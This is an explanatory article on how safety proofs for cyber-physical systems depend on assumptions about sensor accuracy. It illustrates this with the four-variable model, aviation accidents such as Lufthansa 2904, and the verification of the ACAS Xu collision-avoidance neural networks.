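# Trusted-sensor assumptions in verified cyber-physical systems

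## What a safety proof takes for granted about sensors

A cyber-physical system is a computer and a physical process linked by sensors and actuators. Examples are an autopilot and its aircraft, or an emergency braking unit and its car. The sensors turn physical quantities into numbers, a program computes a response, and the actuators (motors, valves, hydraulic jacks) carry it out. The program gets all its information about the outside world through the sensors.

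Three aircraft sensors matter most in what follows. An angle-of-attack vane is a small hinged fin on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air by lining up with the airflow. A pitot tube is an open, forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air, which a computer uses to calculate airspeed. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by timing a radio signal's trip down and back.

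Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has some property in every case its assumptions allow, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. An open-loop property concerns one run of the controller by itself, such as "for these inputs it never gives that output". It can hold whatever the sensors do, because it starts at the program's inputs. A closed-loop safety property, such as "the car never hits the obstacle", concerns the controller and the machine together over time, as each action changes the world and the sensors return those changes as new input. Proving it therefore requires a sensor assumption, which is a premise about how far a reading may differ from the true quantity.

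The proof therefore guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold. If one is false, the theorem remains valid but doesn't apply to the actual machine. This matters for ACAS Xu, a neural-network collision-avoidance system for drones, and for MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX function that pushed the nose down in response to a high angle-of-attack reading from a vane. It also matters for guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals for proving quantitative safety bounds relative to a mathematical model of the world.

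### The four-variable model

*Functional documents for computer systems* (Parnas and Madey, 1995) defines what the documents of an engineering project should contain, and its model shows where the assumption about sensors enters. The model has four groups of quantities. Monitored quantities, m, are things in the world that the user wants the system to measure, such as the true distance to an obstacle. Controlled quantities, c, are things in the world that the system is supposed to influence, such as the car's speed. The inputs, i, and outputs, o, are the values in the computer's input and output registers. Each letter stands for the whole history of those quantities over time, so a requirement can mention delays and rates.

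Five relations connect the four groups. NAT (for "nature") contains the combinations of m and c that physics and the existing surroundings permit. REQ contains the combinations that a correctly working system would permit. IN describes the sensors, and contains the pair (m, i) if the inputs i are possible when the true values are m. OUT does the same for the actuators, linking o to c, and SOF links the inputs to the outputs that the software could produce from them. Parnas and Madey make IN a relation, with several possible readings for one true value, because measurement is imprecise.

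Software is acceptable when, for every m, i, o and c:

IN(m, i) and SOF(i, o) and OUT(o, c) and NAT(m, c) together imply REQ(m, c).

The requirement must allow every physically possible combination of a history of the world, the readings the sensors could give for it, the outputs the program could compute from those readings, and the physical effect those outputs could have.

The programmers choose only SOF. Parnas and Madey point out that if one of the other premises (IN, OUT or NAT) is false, any software behavior counts as acceptable. This follows because an implication with a false premise is true. It also divides responsibility between the device and the software. When the relation describing a device does not hold, they write, the device is broken, and nobody can require the software to meet the system requirements.

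No analysis of the software can establish IN, because SOF begins at the input register. Suppose the register holds "42 meters". The obstacle may be 42 m away and the sensor accurate, or the obstacle may be 27 m away and the sensor reading 15 m too far. The program runs identically in both cases, so anything proved from the code holds in both, including the one where the car crashes. Evidence for IN has to come from bench tests, calibration, failure records and the physics of the sensor.

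A program can check its inputs for plausibility by comparing two sensors, or by rejecting a distance that jumps by 15 m in a hundredth of a second. These checks are useful, but each adds an assumption, such as that the two sensors do not fail in the same way at the same time, or that a bad reading jumps rather than drifts. Parnas and Madey allow for sensor failure with "fail-soft" specifications, extra versions of the condition that pair a weaker IN, describing a broken device, with a weaker REQ. These cover only the failures that someone foresaw and wrote down. For the car, one might require it to stop before the obstacle if the sensor is within its error bound, and to slow to walking pace if the sensor has gone dead.

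Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked on software requirements, reached the same place with fewer symbols. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relationship as

E, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, a condition on the world that the customer wants. S is the specification, a condition at the interface that the machine can meet by itself. E is a set of statements about the environment that hold whatever the machine does, and the symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S with nothing else added. In the paper that Zave and Jackson published together the same year, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", E goes by the name of domain knowledge or domain assumptions. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course definitions taken from that paper, explains such a statement as one describing the environment as it would be without the machine or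 in spite of it. Zave puts the moral strongly: where requirements are concerned, the environment is "the only thing".

In Jackson's example, a lift has a sensor at each floor that is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it. A rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops, so a program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will halt the car 0.25 inch below the floor. The sensor's range and the coasting distance both belong to E. If a mechanic refits the sensor a foot too low, the lift stops a foot lower, even though the program is still correct. Jackson distinguishes accidents of this type from programming errors, since the outcome may be disastrous even if the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification.

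Verification effort has tended to go to the software. *A Case for Specification Validation* (2008) argues that the certification standards and verified-software research agenda of the time dealt almost exclusively with checking software against its requirements and offered few reliable ways to tell whether the requirements were right.

### A car that brakes for an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 m. The engineers believe the distance sensor is never wrong by more than 2 m, so they program the car to brake fully, and keep braking, once the reading falls to 42 m. For simplicity, this example assumes that the program checks the reading continuously and the brakes act immediately.

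| Relation | In the braking car | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | The obstacle stands still and the distance shrinks at the car's speed | Physics, and a look at the road |
| IN | The reading is within 2 m of the true distance | Tests of the sensor |
| SOF | At a reading of 42 m or less, command full braking | Analysis of the code |
| OUT | The command produces 5 m/s² of deceleration | Tests of the brakes |
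| REQ | The car stops before it hits the obstacle | The customer's wishes |

The proof takes one line. When the sensor reads 42 m, the true distance is between 40 and 44 m, and the car needs 40 m to stop, so it stops with 0 to 4 m to spare.

If the sensor overestimates the distance by 15 m, it reads 42 m when the obstacle is 27 m away. After 27 m of braking, the car is still moving at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 27) = √130, or about 11.4 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at roughly 41 km/h. The proof is still correct, because the program commanded full braking at a reading of 42 m, as verified.

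For any error e above 2 m in the dangerous direction, the same formula gives an impact speed of √(10e − 20) m/s. At an error of 3 m, one meter past the bound, the car hits at about 3.2 m/s. Because of the square root, impact speed rises fastest just past the bound, so the guarantee does not weaken gradually there.

A wider error bound of 15 m would fix this case, because the car would brake at a reading of 55 m and stop safely. But it would stop 15 m short of the obstacle with a perfect sensor, and 30 m short with a sensor that reads 15 m too near. Stopping that early in traffic creates a different hazard. Someone therefore has to choose the bound based on evidence about the hardware.

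### Five ways the assumption fails

The simplest failure is noise that exceeds the assumed bound. The sensor works as built, but its errors have a long tail, and heavy spray or a low sun produces a 4 m error where the engineers allowed for 2 m. Better error statistics and a wider margin both help.

A single fault is different because the broken device's error can be of any size. On 19 January 1995 an X-31 research aircraft crashed in California after ice blocked its unheated pitot-static system, which fed the flight control computers. Ladkin (1996) collected the debate that followed among safety specialists. Some called it a software bug, others a design error or a bad requirement. One objected that the flight computer was never meant to detect such a failure and so had behaved as its designers intended. Mary Shafer, an engineer at the NASA center that flew the aircraft, explained that the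 project had explicitly decided against heating the probe and had not modified the flight control system to compensate for icing. On her account, IN held only if people on the ground and in the cockpit kept the aircraft out of icing conditions.

The standard defense against single faults is to fit more sensors than the job needs (redundancy) and to choose or compute one value from their readings (voting). For example, the car could have three distance sensors and use the median reading. If one sensor is wrong by any amount, the median still lies between the two good readings or equals one of them, so it stays within 2 m of the truth and the braking proof still holds. The proof now depends on a new premise, that at most one sensor is wrong at a time.

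In a common-cause failure, a single cause such as ice or a maintenance error makes several sensors wrong together, so their failures are not independent. Suppose each of three sensors has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong on a given trip. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more are wrong is about three in a million. A shared cause that makes all three wrong on one trip in ten thousand is more than thirty times as likely. Adding a fourth and fifth copy of the same sensor would hardly change the total risk.

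A sensor's usual error probabilities don't apply under attack. In spoofing, an attacker feeds the sensor a false signal and chooses the size, direction and timing of the error. Ten years of records showing that a sensor is rarely wrong by 15 m are little evidence that an attacker won't cause a 15 m error.

Finally, a controller can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. Parnas and Madey remark in a footnote that engineers often cannot monitor the quantity of interest and must monitor a related one. A pitot tube, for example, measures pressure, and airspeed is inferred from it. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives an invented example in which a controller releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, assuming that the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to leave. Air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the brake releases when the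 driver doesn't intend to move, even though the engine sensor is working correctly. Voting among three working sensors would not prevent this, since they would all agree.

### Lufthansa 2904

A real case occurred at Warsaw airport on 14 September 1993. After touchdown, an airliner slows down using ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift), reverse thrust and wheel brakes. If the spoilers or reversers deployed fully in flight, the aircraft could crash, so the Airbus A320 keeps both locked until it is on the ground. No single sensor measures whether the aircraft is on the ground, so the designers used the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels.

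According to the Polish authorities' accident report, in the transcription at the University of Bielefeld (1996), the spoilers extend if the shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers depend only on the weight condition. The crew could not override the lock.

Flight 2904 came in through a passing storm front. The pilots had added speed because they expected windshear, a sudden change of wind, and they crossed the 50-foot point at 159 knots. The reference speed for their weight was 130 knots. They also had a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit. They banked right to counter the crosswind and touched down on one leg of the landing gear.

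| Time | Event | Distance from runway threshold | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear touches | 770 m | 170 kt |
| 15:33:51 | Nose gear touches | 1,028 m | 164 kt |
| 15:33:52 | Reverser levers to full | 1,112 m | 164 kt |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear touches | 1,525 m | 154 kt |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully out | 1,680 m | 148 kt |
| 15:34:02 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m | 132 kt |
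| 15:34:19 | End of runway | 2,800 m | 72 kt |
| 15:34:22 | Aircraft hits an embankment | 2,890 m | 58 kt |

The second main landing gear leg touched down nine seconds and about 750 m of runway after the first, and the spoilers and reversers stayed locked during that interval. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the second touchdown. Two of the 70 people on board died, one of the pilots and a passenger.

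The sensors were right throughout those nine seconds. The left shock absorber had too little weight on it, and the wheels were below the required speed because the tyres were skimming on a film of water (aquaplaning). Clive Leyman, an engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear, estimates in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) that the wings were producing 49.5 tonnes of lift at 149 knots. That left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear of an aircraft weighing nearly 59 tonnes, but compressing both struts takes about 12.6 tonnes. He calculates that even a landing with the wings level would have left the brakes locked out for about four seconds.

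Van Lamsweerde suggests that the design may have depended on the false domain property that the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This fits the aquaplaning but doesn't account for the reversers, because wheel speed had no part in unlocking them. The assumption that an aircraft on the runway presses down on each leg with 6.3 tonnes must also have failed.

It is hard to say what the braking logic was. In the report's narrative, the wheel brakes depend on the 72-knot wheel speed, but the report's system description contradicts this and requires the wheels to exceed 80 percent of a reference speed computed by the brake control unit. Leyman gives a third version of the spoiler and reverser condition, in which one main wheel on the ground and a wheel speed of 72 knots are enough. Ladkin found ambiguities and gaps in the crew manual's account of the brakes when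 rewriting it in a formal notation. An assumption this unclearly documented is difficult for anyone to question, including the pilots.

How far the logic caused the accident is debatable. The Polish report names the crew's decisions as the cause and lists the braking design among the things that affected their actions. It faults them for continuing with too much speed and tailwind when they could still have gone around. Leyman's model supports both readings. He estimates the complete stopping distance on the day at 3,160 m and assumes 2,830 m was available. Removing only the braking delay reduces the stopping distance to 2,745 m, and removing the aquaplaning as well reduces it to 2,510 m. Holding the approach speed to 20 knots above the reference, with nothing else changed, reduces it to 2,700 m. He concludes that singling out one cause is not worthwhile. For a safety proof, it matters more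 that the accident could happen without any component failing than which cause ranks first.

Leyman had heard informally that Airbus later added logic to shed part of the lift immediately on touchdown. This settles the aircraft onto its wheels, so the old premise is true more often. The other option he mentions is to loosen the condition, as on the larger A330 and A340, where one main leg plus the nose leg is enough. Loosening it also carries a risk, as another A320 landing described by Airbus shows. In a gusting crosswind, the crew selected full reverse after one main leg had briefly touched. The reversers began to deploy once both main legs were down and compressed, as the logic required, and the crew then decided to take off again. One reverser stayed open until the end of the flight.

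## What was proved about the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu steers a drone away from other aircraft using more than 2 GB of tables. Researchers compressed the tables into small neural networks and then used computers to prove properties of those networks. These properties are open-loop, meaning they describe a network's outputs for given inputs, so proving them doesn't show that the drone and the other aircraft stay apart.

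The networks are research prototypes, not the fielded system. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls them an early prototype. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), the operational logic is stored in certified lookup tables.

### From a decision process to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, a new generation of the collision-avoidance equipment that all large airliners must carry. It handles encounters between one drone (the ownship) and one nearby aircraft (the intruder). Its horizontal logic takes seven inputs.

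| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | Time until the two lose vertical separation | seconds |
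| a_prev | Previous advisory | one of five |

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (COC, meaning no turn is needed), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

Apart from the previous advisory, these inputs are state estimates that other software derives from sensor measurements. One of them, τ, is a forecast. The network receives each input as a single number, without a margin of error.

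The designers treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice under chance. In each state the aircraft takes an action, incurs a cost, and moves to a next state with some probability. The costs make the logic avoid collisions without raising too many unnecessary alerts. The expected cost of advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

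where C is the immediate cost and P is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available there. A computer works out these costs in advance. Katz and colleagues describe the process as partially observable, which means that the model allows for imperfect knowledge of the state. Each table entry still belongs to one definite state.

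The tables are large because the state has many dimensions. Boniol and colleagues count 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 values for each angle and 12 for each speed, which multiply to nearly 90 million states. There is one table for each of the five previous advisories, and each state has five costs, so the tables hold more than 2.2 billion numbers. The system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

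That much memory is a problem for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table's scores, and later replaced it with 45 smaller ones to make each lookup faster. There is one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores the five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Together the networks need less than 3 MB.

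A network also gives an answer for every point between the grid points, and nobody can test them all. Earlier certification work had run the logic through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because a fault could lie between the tested points.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

The networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of the values in the layer before it and outputs max(0, x). The weighted sums are linear equations, but the max is linear only within each of two cases. Either x is at least 0 and the unit outputs x (active), or x is at most 0 and it outputs 0 (inactive). Once each unit's case is fixed, the whole network becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then decide whether any set of numbers satisfies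 them all.

To check a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. It adds constraints that limit the inputs to the region the property covers and require the output to violate the property. If all the constraints can be met together, the query is satisfiable and the solution is a counterexample. If not, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the property for every input in the region, because any violation would have been a solution.

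Each network has 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination of cases would mean solving 2³⁰⁰ separate problems. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairing them as it goes. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and output y = h₁ + h₂. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

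1. Every value starts at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h₁ + h₂, so it sets h₁ to 0.5.
3. The first unit outputs 0.5 while its weighted sum is still 0, so it raises the sum to 0.5.
4. That sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's sum becomes −0.5, and its output of 0 is already right.

All the constraints hold at x = 0.5, so the query is satisfiable. Suppose the query instead requires an output of at least 0.5 from an input between 0 and 0.4. Since x is never negative, the second unit always outputs 0 and y equals x, which is at most 0.4. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and proving this takes only the bounds, with no case splits.

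On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only after trying five times to repair it. Once about a tenth of the units had been split, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. The problem is still NP-complete, so some queries may take extremely long. But in a test with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best of five existing solvers solved three.

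### The ten properties and the 2017 results

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks it was meant for.

| Property | Requirement, in brief | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC's score stays below a threshold | Held on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: COC never has the worst score | Held on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
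| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: not COC | Held on 42 | 8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly: not COC | Held on 42 | 3 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Held on 1 | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | Held on 1 | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: COC or weak left | Violated on 1 | 11 hours |
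| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | Held on 1 | 28 hours |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: COC | Held on 1 | 6 hours |

The researchers responded differently to the two violated properties. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network departed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the behavior was acceptable and the property was wrong. The networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may be told to turn again even when the intruder is far away. The proof method could not have revealed that the property was wrong, so someone who understood the system had to examine the counterexamples and decide.

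The properties reported to have "held" in 2017 were not strictly proved, because Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would have been too slow. The program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots (the basic step of the simplex method) and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues state that these checks raise confidence in the results without guaranteeing them, and they left full proof as a goal for later.

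### Reading property 3

In words, property 3 covers an intruder that is "directly ahead" and "moving towards the ownship". The formal version is much narrower:

- ρ is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- θ is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
- ψ is at least 3.10 radians, so the intruder's heading is within about 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite.
- The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

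The conclusion is that COC does not have the lowest score. This holds if any of the four turns scores lowest, even a weak turn when a strong one is needed, or a turn in the worse direction.

In property 3, the two aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. A network can therefore satisfy the property and still have given its first warning far too late. Determining whether the advisories keep the aircraft apart requires a closed-loop analysis of the network together with the aircraft's motion.

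Property 3 also leaves out three of the 45 networks, the ones for a previous advisory of COC and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. This is reasonable, since COC may be the right answer when the loss of vertical separation is at least a minute away. But τ is an estimate too, and an error in it could cause the system to use one of the excluded networks.

In the property, "directly ahead" describes the numbers the network receives as input. If the sensors report an intruder at 1,700 feet when none is there, the network advises a turn and the property holds. If an intruder really is at 1,700 feet but the reported distance is 2,500, the input lies outside the region the property covers, so the network could output COC without violating it. In the terms of Parnas and Madey's four-variable model, the proof is about SOF (the software) and contains no premise about IN (the sensors).

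The same paper also tested local robustness, which is more closely related to sensor error. A network is δ-locally robust at a point if changing each input by up to δ never changes the advisory. Katz and colleagues tested one network at five arbitrary points. Three were robust at every δ tested, up to 0.1, and the other two stopped being robust somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. If engineers could show that the sensor error never exceeds δ, robustness at a point would guarantee that the network gives the same advisory there as it would with perfect sensors, but not that the advisory is a good one. A version of the test that covered all points at once worked only on small networks.

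### The same networks in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 instances, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds per instance. Three of the 13 tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved all 186. The property held in 139 instances and failed in 47. These tools usually needed a few seconds or less, though one of the harder instances took them between 13 and 18 seconds.

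The instance-by-instance results appear to be listed in property order, so they can be compared with those from 2017. Property 1 has now been proved on all 45 networks, including the four that had timed out. Property 7 is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Property 3 fails on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out.

One result doesn't match the 2017 run. The 2026 tools found violations on 34 of the 36 networks originally tested for property 2, rather than 35. Rounding in the earlier run is one possible explanation.

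Rounding has also remained a problem for the contest. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that met the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 the organizers checked each submitted input against the exact constraints and ran it through one fixed version of the software that executes the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because many verification algorithms use real numbers while the network runs on rounded ones.

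The verifiers can have bugs too. Three tools received penalties on the ACAS Xu instances. One of them was penalized 46 times after a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but the answer "no counterexample exists" has no such quick test. The organizers' long-term goal is to require tools to support that answer with a proof that a separate program could check.

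### Replacing the networks or backing them up

A network can satisfy most of the ten properties and still be a poor copy of the table, because the properties cover only selected regions and none of them tests agreement with the table. Boniol and colleagues compared the advisories of five of the 45 networks with the table's. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of states where its advisory is COC, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where it is a turn. These figures count all mismatches equally, whether the network gives a weak left instead of a strong left or misses a warning, so they don't show how many of the errors are dangerous. Katz and colleagues had cited early results in which compression did not compromise safety. Both findings could be true if most mismatches are between similar turns.

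One remedy, a safety net, keeps the networks but stores the original table entries for regions where the networks are unreliable. This uses some of the memory the networks save and complicates the system.

Boniol and colleagues instead replace the networks with binary decision diagrams. These diagrams give a true-or-false result by testing bits one at a time, and they save space by storing identical parts only once. Boniol and colleagues write each table state as 30 bits and build one diagram per advisory, which is true for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. They also checked that exactly one diagram is true for each state. The order of the tests strongly affects the size of the diagrams. For one of the five tables, a better order reduced the diagrams from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

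The diagrams drop the costs and keep only the final advisory, which they reproduce exactly. To verify a property, a program intersects the set of states that would violate it with the set that the diagram describes, and checks whether the intersection is empty. The diagrams remove the approximation error between table and network, but they don't correct errors in the state estimate. They take the same inputs as the table, so a wrong distance selects the wrong entry.

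## ACAS Xu in flight, with and without sensor error

ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second, and a series of advisories can end in a collision even if each one is reasonable on its own. For example, when an intruder approaches head-on, a strong turn either left or right would avoid it. If the system alternates between left and right, each advisory still satisfies a rule such as "do not report clear of conflict", but the turns cancel out and the drone flies almost straight ahead.

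A closed-loop proof therefore has to follow the encounter from one second to the next and assume something about the sensors. The simplest assumption is that their readings are exact. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, assumed this in their main result and then tried to relax it.

### Growing a reachable set from cells

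Parts of the ACAS X family were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built HorizontalCAS, an open-source imitation of an early ACAS Xu. It has 40 small networks and fixes the drone's speed at 200 feet per second (118 knots) and the intruder's at 185 feet per second. Their method computes a reachable set, which contains all the states the two aircraft can get into.

1. Divide all the intruder's possible relative positions and headings into small cells.
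2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find every advisory the network could give somewhere inside it.
3. For each of those advisories, move the whole cell forward by one second and mark every cell that the result touches.
4. Repeat from the marked cells until a near mid-air collision (NMAC) cell is marked or the set stops changing.

The computation starts with the set of all cells at 80 seconds before the loss of vertical separation. At each step it also adds the cells at the edge of sensor range, since an intruder could appear there late. If the set stops changing and contains no near mid-air collision (NMAC), the aircraft stay apart forever, because another step would produce the same set.

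The reachable set is deliberately too large. Step 2 treats an advisory that is possible anywhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it, and step 3 counts a cell as fully reachable if the result touches only a corner. This over-approximation is harmless when the proof succeeds, because the set contains all the true states. When the proof fails, the NMAC may be real or may come from the extra states. Smaller cells reduce the excess but take longer to check. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), by the same two researchers, describes one way the excess arises. If a cell's next step overlaps the cell itself, the analysis can never rule that cell out, even if the real system always leaves it.

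The analysis of HorizontalCAS used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion verifier queries, and took 227 CPU-hours. The reachable set contained no NMAC when vertical separation ran out, and it stopped changing 115 seconds later. This proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart, about twice the 500-foot NMAC radius.

The result assumes that the drone turns at exactly the advised rate and that the intruder never turns. Allowing the turn rates to vary slightly made an NMAC reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to issue alerts more readily, and the new version tolerated turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not verify safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. They also say the method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder at least as maneuverable as the drone, because the intruder could chase the drone into an NMAC.

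Another limitation is that the analysis checks the aircraft only once a second. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection to an earlier reachability analysis of ACAS Xu. The gap between checks doesn't matter at HorizontalCAS's speeds, because the aircraft close at no more than 385 feet per second. If they are 1,046 feet apart at two consecutive checks, they cannot come closer than about 850 feet in between.

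### Widening the cells by 5 percent

To model sensor error, Julian and Kochenderfer widened each cell before determining which advisories were possible. The intruder's true position is inside the original cell, but its reported position may be outside it. They extended the position boundaries by 5 percent of the distance to the cell's center and left the heading unchanged.

At 20,000 feet, a 5 percent error is 1,000 feet, twice the NMAC radius. An intruder that appears to be straight ahead could be 1,000 feet to the left or right. The error shrinks as the aircraft approach each other, but waiting for a better reading leaves less time to turn. At 2,000 feet the error is only 100 feet, but two aircraft closing head-on at 385 feet per second are then about five seconds apart. In that time, a strong turn at the 3.5 degrees per second used in the analysis moves the drone only about 160 feet sideways.

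The wider cells made the network analysis about a hundred times slower, which would turn 227 CPU-hours into more than 22,000, or over two and a half years on a single core. The analysis also could no longer verify safety. Many cells now allowed both a strong left and a strong right, whatever the previous advisory had been, so the analysis could not rule out that a drone would keep reversing its turn until it reached an NMAC.

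The analysis does not prove that a 5 percent sensor error would cause a collision under HorizontalCAS. It overestimates the reachable states by grouping them into cells, and it lets the error change every second, always in the most harmful direction. A sensor that consistently places the intruder 3 percent too far left would not produce alternating left and right turns. Random noise might produce a few reversals, but a long series of them could be very unlikely. Even so, the guarantee of 1,046 feet no longer applies, because it covered only exact readings.

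Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or adding a rule against repeated ones. They had tested such a rule on VerticalCAS, a sister system that advises climbs and descents. When the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, the system kept reversing its advice and NMACs became reachable. Preventing a second reversal made them unreachable. Julian and Kochenderfer report no proof that either change works for HorizontalCAS with sensor error. Their introduction nevertheless lists sensor error, along with pilot delay, as an uncertainty the method can account for when proving safety.

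### Searching backward from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They acknowledge that a real system has to handle worse conditions, but a safe system should at least pass under these.

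Bak and Tran extend an idea from Jia and Rinard's *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021). If a program rounds every input to a grid before passing it to the network, the network has only finitely many inputs, and a computer can try them all. Jia and Rinard did this for open-loop properties, running a network on all 860,672 grid points in less than a second. Bak and Tran round the state of the two aircraft rather than the network's inputs, and use the rounded system to follow an encounter over time.

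The search works backward from near mid-air collisions (NMACs), because starting from every possible encounter would take a lot of computation. It first divides all the NMAC states into small sets. For each set, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keeps only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the NMAC. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain, which rules out that set, or until it reaches an encounter that starts beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet. It then replays any such encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the NMAC still occurs, the counterexample is real.

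A coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets to check. The search usually found a real counterexample within a minute. In one, a slow drone starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path. Both collisions happen without any sensor error.

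A third counterexample does suggest how sensor error could make matters worse. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's bearing wraps around from −180 to 180 degrees. The intruder, directly behind the drone, has hardly moved, but the network's input has jumped from one end of its scale to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A tiny bearing error from a real sensor could trigger the same jump.

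Using a finer grid, Bak and Tran could prove safety only for drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than airliners cruise. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 964.1 feet per second, just below that range, their search found another real collision. At HorizontalCAS's two fixed speeds, however, they proved the rounded system safe in about a minute, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

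The proof applies to the rounded system, and Bak and Tran note that the original networks could still be unsafe at the same speeds. Rounding to a 250-foot grid introduces a position error of up to 125 feet along each axis. The proof covers this error only because it is always the same for the same state, unlike sensor noise. The once-a-second checks also matter more here, because two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide NMAC circle in about 0.4 seconds, so a collision could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran suggest closing this gap by enlarging the initial sets.

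### What the simulations measured

Before these proofs, the main evidence for safety came from simulation. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) simulated millions of encounters with sensor noise and found that the networks did better on most measures than the table they replaced. Bak and Tran cite an evaluation of 1.5 million encounters in which the probability of an NMAC was about 1 in 10,000. Those encounters also included realistic maneuvers, which Bak and Tran's proof leaves out.

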